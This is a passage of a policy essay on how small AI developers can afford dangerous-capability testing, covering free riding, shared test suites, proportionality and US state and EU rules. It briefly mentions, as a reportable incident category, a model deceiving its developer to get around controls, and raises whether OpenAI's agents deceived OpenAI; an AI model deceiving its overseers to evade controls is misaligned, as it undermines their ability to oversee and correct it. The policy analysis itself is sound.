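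### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

A developer that lacks something might hope that others will provide it, which economists call free riding. This is a common problem with public goods, which people can use without using them up and which nobody can be stopped from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that free riding may lead markets to provide too little AI safety, since a company pays for its own safety measures but much of the benefit goes to others. The paper also points out that only some of what safety requires is a public good. Any number of people can use the same testing tool, but computing power, funding and specialists are scarce, and whoever has them can keep others from using them.

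The harm from free riding depends on how people's efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004), which builds on Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 work, compares three cases using the example of a city defended by walls. If a wall's strength depends on the work of all its builders, their efforts add up. If attackers climb over at the lowest point, only the weakest effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, only the best effort counts.

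Varian puts this into a short formula. Party *i* makes an effort *xᵢ*, which costs *cᵢ* per unit, and gains *vᵢ* if the system works. The efforts combine into a total *F*, and the system works with probability *P(F)*, which rises with *F* but more and more slowly. Each party chooses its effort to maximise

*vᵢP(F) − cᵢxᵢ*

where *F* is the sum, the maximum or the minimum of all the efforts. When efforts add up, a party stops where one more unit of effort costs it as much as it gains, so that *vᵢP′(F) = cᵢ*. The group as a whole would want the cheapest party to continue until that cost equalled the gain to everyone. Individuals therefore stop too early. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work under the sum and best-effort rules, and everyone else free rides. Under the weakest-effort rule, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for all,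 because the others gain nothing by doing more.

A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 20 developers would each lose $10 million if a shared defence failed, and spending *x* million dollars on it reduces the chance of failure to *e⁻ˣ*. If only total spending matters and each developer considers only its own losses, they will together spend $2.3 million and leave a 10% chance of failure. Beyond that point, an extra dollar saves the developer who spends it less than a dollar, but it saves each of the other 19 just as much. The best total for the group is therefore higher, at $5.3 million, which would cut the chance of failure to 0.5%.

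Under the weakest-effort rule, each of the 20 developers has to spend $2.3 million, or $46 million in total, to bring the chance of failure down to 10%. This is the best the group can do, and each developer has reason to go along with it. If one of them is replaced by a developer that would lose only $2 million from a failure, the newcomer spends just $0.7 million. The others then gain nothing by spending more than that, and the chance of failure rises to 50%. The other 19 could pay the newcomer about $0.8 million to spend the full $2.3 million and still be about $45 million better off as a group.

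The theory has some experimental support. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least under the weakest-effort rule and most under the best-effort rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Real situations are rarely so clear-cut. Cornes (2007) treats the two rules as extremes, with intermediate cases in which the lowest or highest contribution matters more than the rest but doesn't determine the outcome alone.

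### Which tasks fit which case

Varian was writing about the reliability and security of computer systems. Extending his three cases to AI developers requires judgement, and the table shows one reasonable way to do it.

| Task | Closest case | Reason | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a reusable test | Best effort | One excellent test for a danger makes most poorer ones unnecessary | A capable group builds it and the others use it |
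| Searching for ways around safeguards | Sum | Each team may find a weakness that the others missed | Many teams search and tell each other |
| Containing a model and protecting its weights | Weakest effort | Attackers can pick the developer with the poorest defences | Every developer meets a minimum |

It makes sense for a small developer to use someone else's test, but it can't count on anyone building one, because people free ride most in the best-effort case. A large laboratory has plenty of reason to build tests for itself, but it can keep them private. Outsiders then couldn't use the tests, so they would no longer be a public good.

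*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar problem in the AI supply chain. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to run chatbots. Extra safety training by the provider makes the model safer for all the agencies, while training by an agency helps only that agency. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each agency over its fee. Since it can't capture the full value of a safer model in these fees, it may invest too little. Competition, however, generally leads the agencies to invest more than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole.

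The model covers everyday errors, such as a chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, for which it probably understates the problem. A travel agency suffers from its chatbot's mistakes and will pay something to avoid them, but most victims of a bioweapon would never have bought anything from the developer.

Containment fits the weakest-effort case less neatly than test design fits the best-effort case. An attacker gains little by moving to a badly protected model if it is also much less capable, so a developer two years behind the frontier doesn't undo everyone else's work. Containment is therefore one of Cornes' intermediate cases, but it moves closer to the weakest-effort case as smaller developers catch up. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 suggests that an attacker who wants that model's level of ability no longer needs to defeat a closed model's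 safeguards.

In Varian's analysis of liability, when preventing failure depends on everyone's combined effort, fining the party that can prevent it most cheaply leads to the right amount of effort. When it depends on the weakest effort, strict liability, which makes a party pay for damage whether or not it was careless, generally doesn't work. A court has to set a standard of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it. For AI developers, this would mean a common minimum standard for containment that a small company could know in advance.

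Competitors may also have more reason to help the weakest developer than they think. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which extra resources can improve safety in some markets, especially those with few firms, because developers can then spend more on safety as well as capabilities. But a developer given money for safety may use the money this frees up to release faster. Help in kind, such as a ready-made test or a few weeks of an expert's time, is harder to divert.

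### What a shared test suite would save

Suppose 20 developers each need a suite of dangerous-capability tests that costs $5 million to design and $0.2 million to run on one model. If every developer builds its own, they spend 20 × ($5 million + $0.2 million) = $104 million in total. If they share one suite, they spend $5 million + 20 × $0.2 million = $9 million. Sharing cuts each developer's cost from $5.2 million to $0.45 million. For Z.ai, that would have been 0.4% of its 2025 revenue instead of 5%.

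These numbers are invented, but for any number of developers *n*, sharing saves *n* − 1 times the cost of design and nothing on the runs. The percentage saved therefore falls as running costs rise. If running costs tripled every year, the low end of the increase that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best models, a run would cost $1.8 million after two years. The shared suite would then cost $41 million in total, compared with $136 million for separate ones.

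The sum also leaves out elicitation, which someone has to redo for each model even when developers share the test. If elicitation costs $1 million per model, sharing costs $29 million in total. That is still much cheaper than the alternative, but most of the money now goes to work that each developer needs done separately. A developer that skips elicitation to save money may get a reassuring score only because the test failed to bring out what its model can do.

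| Arrangement for 20 developers | Without elicitation | With $1 million of elicitation per model |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suite for each developer | $104 million | $124 million |
| One shared suite | $9 million | $29 million |
| Two shared suites by different teams, both run on every model | $18 million | $38 million |

Developers who share an evaluation suite can all miss the same danger. If 20 developers each have a model with a particular danger, and any suite has a 10% chance of missing it, then with one shared suite there is a 10% chance that they all miss it. With 20 independent suites, at least one developer will almost certainly find the danger, but there is an 88% chance that at least one will miss it. Separate suites are better if whoever finds the danger warns the rest. They are worse if developers keep their results to themselves and one careless release is enough to cause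 the harm.

Two shared suites from different teams look like a good compromise. They would cost about a sixth as much as 20 separate suites, and if their blind spots were independent, the chance that both miss the danger would be 1%. The true chance would be higher, because the teams would have read the same papers and perhaps hired from the same few laboratories. The 20 small developers would have the same problem if they built their own suites, and many would probably copy whatever public test was available.

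Sharing a test also makes it easier for its questions to leak into training data and for developers to tune their models to them. Some of the questions would have to stay secret, so somebody other than the developers would have to hold them. A test can also be dangerous if misused, which limits who can have a copy.

### Own staff or shared staff?

The savings apply mainly to design. For the rest of the work, a small developer has good reasons to want its own staff, who can test a model during training and after every change without waiting for an outside group to be available. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers often have little time and limited access. A company that updates its model every few weeks would need them almost constantly.

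A developer's own staff also know the system. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's mathematics results improved with a prompt from its developer, Z.ai, that an outsider might never have thought of. Reuel and colleagues note that only developers can report with authority on where their training data came from and what infrastructure they use. An evaluator who doesn't know what a model was trained on may have trouble telling real skill from memorised answers.

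A small company may also hesitate to rely on its competitors, which employ many of the best testers. A rival that tests a model before its release learns how good it is, and could use a bad result in its marketing. Cooperation could also cause legal trouble. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the leading laboratories that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. A small developer with one part-time lawyer would presumably be even more cautious.

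Pooling has advantages besides saving money. An evaluator who has tested 20 models has seen more ways for a test to go wrong than someone who has tested only one. Weidinger and colleagues argue that early American food regulators could not have run such long and large experiments if testing had not been concentrated in one agency. In those experiments, which lasted several years, Harvey Wiley's government team fed suspect chemicals to a group of volunteers known as the "Poison Squad".

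Pooling can also make evaluators more independent, though it doesn't guarantee it. Outside testers depend on developers to grant access voluntarily, and one expert told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side." If 20 developers pay equally into a common fund, an evaluator supported by that fund would keep 95% of its income if one left. But the developers may share an interest in lenient tests, so they shouldn't be the only ones who choose the evaluator.

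It seems best for a small developer to handle the work that depends on its own model and share the rest. It would use common tests, rely on outside experts for rare skills, and employ a few people who can adapt the tests to its model. Work that requires both rare skills and close knowledge of the model is harder to divide. In expert red-teaming of a biological risk, for example, an outside specialist and the developer's staff would have to work together.

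### Shared tools and consortia

Developers can already share some evaluation software. Weidinger and colleagues list the research group EleutherAI's evaluation harness, HELM and the work of the industry body MLCommons, along with publicly funded efforts such as AISI's platform Inspect. A platform like Inspect saves a developer weeks of engineering by providing the code to run a model through a set of tasks and record the results. But somebody still has to supply good tasks, get the model to perform at its best and interpret the score.

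Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish tools and written procedures, which can spread easily, from the expertise needed to apply them, which remains concentrated in certain institutions and regions. A free platform with a month of expert help narrows the gap between a small developer and a large one much more than the platform alone. The tool also has to suit the product. Weidinger and colleagues warn that evaluations can't be "one size fits all", and cite a December 2023 count in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. A shared set of tests may cover what a model can do for an expert attacker but miss what happens when a downstream developer puts it in a children's toy.

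A consortium could organise the people as well as the software. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed one that would bring together AI developers and third-party evaluators. It would decide which evaluations matter most, accredit evaluators, assign them the work and protect their independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared a race to the bottom. They also worried that evaluators were too few and too similar, that they duplicated some work and neglected other risks, and that barriers to sharing knowledge kept them from learning from each other.

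They argue partly that a consortium would reduce the number of agreements needed. They listed six third-party evaluators of the most advanced models in September 2023. If 20 developers each had to negotiate access, secrecy and payment with all six, they would need 120 agreements. If each developer and evaluator signed one agreement with a consortium instead, they would need 26. This matters most to small developers, since a large laboratory has a legal department to handle agreements, while a start-up may have to take an engineer off other work.

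The proposal concerned the most advanced systems, and extending it to smaller developers raises the question of who pays. A flat fee would keep out the companies that need the consortium most. A fee proportional to revenue would make the largest laboratories pay nearly everything, and they might then expect to run the consortium. They would still benefit if the tests caught a dangerous model before a smaller competitor released it, because an incident at any company could bring stricter rules for all of them. Yet best-effort goods attract free riders, so voluntary contributions would probably fall short, and some public money would help.

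Researchers have shown that less formal cooperation works for some purposes. The study by Reuel and colleagues came from the EvalEval Coalition, whose contributors include people from universities, Hugging Face and EleutherAI. Some of them had worked on models or evaluations that the study analysed. They disclosed this and applied the same procedure to every source. A consortium that judged its members' unreleased models would need stricter rules, since a favourable result could be worth a lot of money.

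### How much testing is proportionate?

Pooling makes tests cheaper, but a regulator still has to decide how many a small company should run. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) address this question in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate possible systemic risks. EU law also requires every measure to be proportionate, which means suitable, necessary and balanced.

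An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Four suggested criteria are that it be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, specific to the risk in question, and scientifically rigorous. A well-built test that every model passes is still not sensitive enough.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. The burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the test, as well as interference with the provider's business, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the information it provides. To judge this, the regulator considers how risky the model seems, how the provider distributes it, how large the provider is and how far the provider caused its own difficulties.

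Like AISI, the paper favors starting with cheap tests and moving on to more demanding ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. It gives the example of three tests of whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval makes the task artificially easy by showing the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails is therefore unlikely to be dangerous in real conditions, but passing is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but it requires the evaluator to set up several connected systems. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval and add the other two if there were signs of higher risk.

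This would be a considerable relief for many small developers. A company with a modest model could stop after an inexpensive screening test. A company whose model is a few months behind the frontier would probably need further testing, whatever its revenue. According to the paper, the EU's precautionary principle also gives considerable weight to continuing the tests until evaluators are confident in their risk estimate.

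The provider's size is harder to deal with. If a regulator accepts a less informative test because the company is small, it may know less about a dangerous model than about an equally dangerous one from a large laboratory. That is a poor outcome when safety depends most on the weakest effort. Pooling can help because the balance depends on the burden, which a shared test suite reduces. In the example above, a developer's share of the design costs falls from $5 million to $250,000. It may be reasonable to require a small company to run a test even when requiring it to build that test would be excessive. Regulators could therefore make good tests available to small providers before they consider relaxing the requirements.

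The method still leaves a lot to judgement. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to measure how much information an evaluation provides or to weigh that against its burden. They ask researchers who develop tests to document the costs and compare them with those of other tests, much as Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish prices. Without such figures, neither small developers nor regulators can show whether a test is too expensive.

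### What a developer cannot hand over

Other organisations can design a small developer's tests, lend it experts and run many of the evaluations. The developer has to keep the tasks that depend on its control of the model, most importantly the decision to release it. Somebody in the company needs the authority to delay a launch and enough knowledge to question an outside report. They need to ask whether the testers had the version that the company plans to release, whether the tests drew out the model's full abilities, and which dangers were not tested for. If nobody on the staff can understand the answers, the company is relying on a report that it can't assess.

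The developer also has to give the testers the access and technical help they need, including honest information about the training data. When it changes the model, it has to work out which results no longer apply and repeat those tests. A downstream developer that trains someone else's model further has to do the same, because the original developer's tests don't cover the modified version.

If a small developer serves its model itself, it must be able to detect misuse, keep logs, close accounts and shut the model down. It can pay a security firm to monitor alerts, but someone with the authority to act must always be reachable. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each, though a small company can manage with fewer if they take turns on call. The developer must also protect the model's weights, because containment at other companies won't help once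 an attacker has stolen them.

A developer that publishes its weights has to complete the important tests before it gives up these controls. If it lacks the staff to run them, it can at least give others time to do so. Moonshot planned 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, which is about enough time for AISI's automated tests but not for expert red-teaming.

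## What do laws ask of developers of different sizes?

No American state law on advanced AI would have required Moonshot to wait 11 days, or any time at all, before publishing Kimi K3's weights. California, New York and Illinois mainly require the largest developers to publish how they handle severe risks and to follow what they publish. The European Union requires safety testing regardless of the developer's revenue.

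California's governor approved the state legislature's *SB 53* on 29 September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first law on frontier AI. New York's governor signed the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adopted its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026.

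| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Training compute, in operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Revenue above which a developer owes more | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
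| Duties of every covered developer | Short report on each new model; incident reports | Short report on each new model; incident reports | Short report on each new model; incident reports | Evaluations, risk reduction, security, incident reports |
| Duties of large developers only | Risk framework; summaries of risk assessments | As in California, plus registration and fees | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | None |
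| Deadline for the first incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### The American states

The states use the same two thresholds. Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26 operations, and the $500 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the threshold by moving its laboratory into a small subsidiary. Because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales jump from $300 million to $3 billion remains "small" until the following January.

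Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Most of this information would be on an ordinary product page. Frontier developers also must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The laws define this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

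Large developers must write a framework for managing these risks. It must describe the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, how the company assesses and reduces the danger, how it uses third parties, and how it protects unreleased weights. The company must also publish summaries of its assessments with each new model. New York and Illinois also require summaries, normally every three months, of risks from the company's internal use of its models.

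In practice a large developer has to run some tests, because it could hardly follow its own framework without them, but it chooses the tests and the pass mark. New York and Illinois can fine a company for breaking its framework, which gives a cautious company some reason to promise less.

Both states set small fines, capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and these apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general can't use the main penalty clause against it.

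### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

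The audit examines whether the company has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. It doesn't have to include a new test of any model. An auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully followed a weak framework.

In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first. Accountants may not know enough about AI safety, and AI researchers may lack formal audit experience or sufficient independence. A company that has just passed the revenue threshold gets 90 days before the requirement applies, and its larger rivals might already have hired the best auditors. California passed its own two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026.

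Federal rules could eventually replace some of these duties. New York can accept reports made under an equivalent federal system instead of its own incident reports. Illinois would let a developer follow federal rules in place of its entire act, but only if those rules also require independent audits. The federal measures so far are voluntary. They include a government review of new frontier models, which a June 2026 executive order set up, according to Latham & Watkins, and the White House Accord of September 2026.

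### When the reporting clock starts

The deadlines look stricter in New York and Illinois than in Europe, but they apply to far fewer events. Both states define four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
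- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as long as nobody had yet been hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face is another borderline case. If it injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion, it would be reportable under these definitions only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in the way described in the fourth category.

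The EU's deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers advanced models. Its chapter on safety and security sets out four of the deadlines.

| Harm to which the model contributed | First report to the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
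| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In Europe, a stolen model is reportable before anyone uses it to do harm, when a warning would help most.

Small companies shouldn't find it too hard to meet these deadlines. A first report in New York needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Noticing the incident is harder. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe it has, and Europe's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. If a company never checks its logs, the reporting period may never begin.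 The EU Code partly addresses this problem, because it also commits developers to look for incidents, for example in police reports, research papers and social media.

### How the EU treats smaller developers

The AI Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it lets the European Commission designate others. Developers must meet these duties whether or not they sign the voluntary Code of Practice, but they can rely on the Code's safety chapter to comply, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice*.

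The Code's chairs didn't expect many small companies to need it. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* says they drafted the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, because systemic risk concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. But a fixed threshold gets easier to reach over time. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but many start-ups could raise the smaller sum.

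A covered developer has to assess its model before release, using evaluations that are at least state of the art. Under the Code, it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, as in the American states, but it has to justify them to the AI Office in a detailed report on the model.

Samwald and colleagues make several allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises and for "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger. The Commission defined a small mid-cap in 2025 as a firm with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. These firms can:

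- shorten the report on their model to reflect their size and capacity;
- put one board member in charge of overseeing systemic risk, where a large company would be expected to have a committee;
- rely on periodic checks by the board instead of an internal audit department.

None of these allowances excuses a small firm from testing its model. That seems right, because a company of fifty people has little use for a committee of directors, but the danger depends on the model, whatever the company's size. It is also consistent with Mougan and colleagues' approach to proportionality.

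The AI Office may also give small firms "support or resources" to help them arrange access for outside evaluators after release, but the Code doesn't guarantee this. The Code also recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but it doesn't create a fund or organisation to do so.

### External evaluators, and models no riskier than an earlier one

The Code generally requires independent experts to evaluate a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A developer doesn't need independent evaluators if it has shown the model to be comparably safe to another, or if it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. It must explain in its report which exception applies.

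The second exception protects a small company from a requirement it cannot meet. However, it would help most when evaluators are scarce, and evaluators are more likely to turn away a small company than a large one. The small company's model could then reach the public without any independent test. A national body could prevent this by testing models when no other evaluator is available.

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, to the model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Publishing the weights is one acceptable way to provide access, so an open-weight developer has to do almost nothing extra to comply with this part of the Code.

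To compare a new model with an earlier one, the developer first identifies a "safe reference model", whose risks it can show to be acceptable. It then shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" on the same risk. The judgement relies partly on comparable benchmark results, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an entry in Kris Yotam's wiki.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's three sizes of model, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, at the same time. If the company can demonstrate that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar protections to Sonnet, it can use the Opus demonstration for Sonnet too. It is then excused from external evaluation and no longer has to arrange free access for evaluators, update the report every six months or publish a summary of it.

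This saves a lot of duplicate work, but mostly for companies with several models. A start-up with only one model has no earlier one to compare it with. It would struggle to use a rival's closed model for comparison because it wouldn't know enough about how the rival built and protected it. Even if the two models had equal benchmark scores, an open new model could be less safe than a closed reference model because users can remove the open model's safeguards.

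Another exemption is more useful to small developers. Developers don't have to apply the Code's protections against theft to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download. A thief would gain little from stealing it. As open models improve, this exemption will cover more closed models from smaller companies.

### Four invented developers

Suppose it is 2028, the laws haven't changed, and four developers offer models in all three states and the EU. The first three have signed the Code.

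The giant has $60 billion in revenue and a closed model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. A smaller frontier firm has $200 million in revenue and a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. An open-weight firm has $100 million in revenue, 400 employees and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. A fine-tuner with $20 million in revenue trains the open-weight firm's model for another 10^23 operations and sells the result.

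| Duty | Giant | Frontier firm with $200 million | Open-weight firm | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework (three states) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Short report on each model (three states) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Critical incident reports (three states) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
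| External evaluators (EU Code) | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Serious incident reports (EU) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The giant has to meet all of the laws' requirements, and it can afford to. It also shares the cost of administering the New York and Illinois laws with the other large developers. The maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, would equal about nine minutes of its revenue.

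In the United States, the frontier firm with $200 million in revenue has to report a catastrophe but doesn't have to look for the danger beforehand. In Europe it has to do all the testing. It may not qualify as small there, because its turnover is above €150 million at recent exchange rates and its balance sheet probably exceeds €129 million if it could pay for a training run that cost about $280 million.

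The open-weight firm has no duties under the three state laws. Illinois encourages frontier developers to report incidents that involve their less compute-intensive models, but this firm isn't a frontier developer. In Europe it has to evaluate its model before publishing the weights, though it can write a shorter report. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk. If the firm's model were as efficient as Kimi K2.5, even the European duties might not apply. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 falls below both compute thresholds, so the EU would cover it only if the Commission designated it.

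The fine-tuner has no duties as a model developer anywhere. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Here that threshold would be 10^25 operations, 100 times what the fine-tuner used. Yet a little further training can remove a model's refusals or make it better at hacking. The fine-tuner may have other duties in Europe depending on the product it builds, but the original developer remains responsible for the Code's evaluations.

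The Code asks the original developer to use safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and to tell downstream companies how to report incidents. These measures are sensible, but they can't replace testing the modified model, which the original developer may never see.

The American definitions are less clear about someone who fine-tunes a model already trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York and Illinois both count the original training run when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. Under New York's law, a developer also counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute, which seems to exclude most fine-tuners. Illinois's wording is slightly different, and a court could perhaps read it more broadly.

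A company that only hosts the open-weight model would also fall outside the state laws, since these laws impose duties on those who train models. Under these laws, nobody in America would then have to test the model or report an incident it caused.

### Do fixed duties shut out small rivals?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it helps the companies it is supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, partly because it can keep newcomers out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy, known as regulatory capture. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before.

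The economic argument is a good one. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold and about 0.003% for the giant. Large companies also have more lawyers, more contact with officials and more influence over best practice. If regulators define "state of the art" by what the richest laboratory does, start-ups will not be able to keep up.

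But the American laws are poor evidence for this theory. They put their expensive duties on large developers and exempt most small companies, and a company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to ask for that exemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York's amendment went further, replacing a definition of large developers based on compute with one based on revenue, so that fewer developers have the additional duties.

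The objection applies better to the EU, which has no revenue exemption from testing. In the invented example of the shared test suite, a developer that built its own tests paid $6.2 million, including elicitation. The open-weight firm's training run would cost about $42 million at the chip prices assumed above, so testing would add 15%, compared with only about 2% for the frontier firm with $200 million in revenue. An extra 15% could lead a small company to avoid the European market or train its model just below the threshold.

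Pooling would reduce the open-weight firm's bill to $1.45 million, or 3.5% of its training cost. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has also released a public-domain template for the framework that the Code requires. Its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) covers risk analysis, evaluations, security and the division of responsibilities, which a start-up would otherwise pay a lawyer to draft. Developers would still need experts, such as virologists, for the testing itself. If Europe wants small developers to meet the same testing standard, the AI Office needs to guarantee support that is now only a possibility.

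### Do revenue thresholds let dangerous models through?

The opposite objection is that the American laws are too lenient on small companies. A laboratory funded by investors could have almost no sales and still train one of the world's most capable models, yet the state laws wouldn't require it to publish any test results. Exempting it would be especially risky if overall safety depends on the developer that does the least to prevent harm.

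The reply that small companies can rarely afford 10^26 operations is less convincing now that companies other than the largest can raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Z.ai's valuation shows that a company with low revenue can have access to plenty of money, and Kimi K2.5 shows that a capable model may need far less compute.

Defenders of the thresholds can also point out that a smaller developer usually trails the leaders. By the time it releases a model, larger companies have probably tested something similar, and the authorities know roughly what to expect. This is a good reason not to repeat every expensive evaluation. But if the earlier model was closed, with monitoring and filters that the new open model lacks, the authorities wouldn't have learned much from its tests about what people could do with the new one.

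A third reply is that states can start with the largest companies, which gives officials time to learn, and extend the rules later. From 2028, New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends, and it can consider additional reporting requirements. But the office will learn mostly from large frontier developers, because it receives no routine risk assessments from smaller ones and no required incident reports about models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

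The objection about dangerous exemptions seems stronger than the one about capture, at least in the United States. A state could address both by requiring staged testing, of the kind Mougan and colleagues favour, from any developer whose model approaches the frontier on public benchmarks. Revenue would then determine how much help the developer gets and how much paperwork it must do. Someone would need to check the first stage, since a developer could avoid the next one by making little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

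## What should national bodies do themselves?

A national body is the obvious candidate to check that first stage, because it doesn't sell models and can put the same effort into every developer's model. How well it could do this depends on its money, staff and legal powers, which differ greatly between the United States, Britain and the European Union.

### What governments can add

OpenAI made part of the case for public testing in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law, which listed government assets that no company can replicate. These include classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of the blueprint, Khan (2026) agrees that these assets exist but argues that evaluators can't easily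 use them yet. CAISI's staff would need clearances, and other agencies would need a way to pass classified data to an office in the Commerce Department. Developers also still hold much of what a test requires, such as the model and the people who know the latest methods.

National bodies can compare different developers' models on equal terms. A company knows its own model well but usually sees only the public version of a rival's. CAISI could compare GLM-5.2 with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were switched off. AISI's first trends report, published in December 2025, included research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

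National bodies can also test a model without a request from its developer. This matters most for smaller and foreign developers that publish their weights. Z.ai had released no cyber results for GLM-5.2, so the tests by CAISI and AISI gave the public the first independent government figures on the model. A private evaluator could have downloaded the same weights, but someone would have had to pay for the work, and Z.ai had little reason to.

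Independence is less certain, because a public institute answers to a government that may have its own interest in the result.

### CAISI, AISI and the EU AI Office

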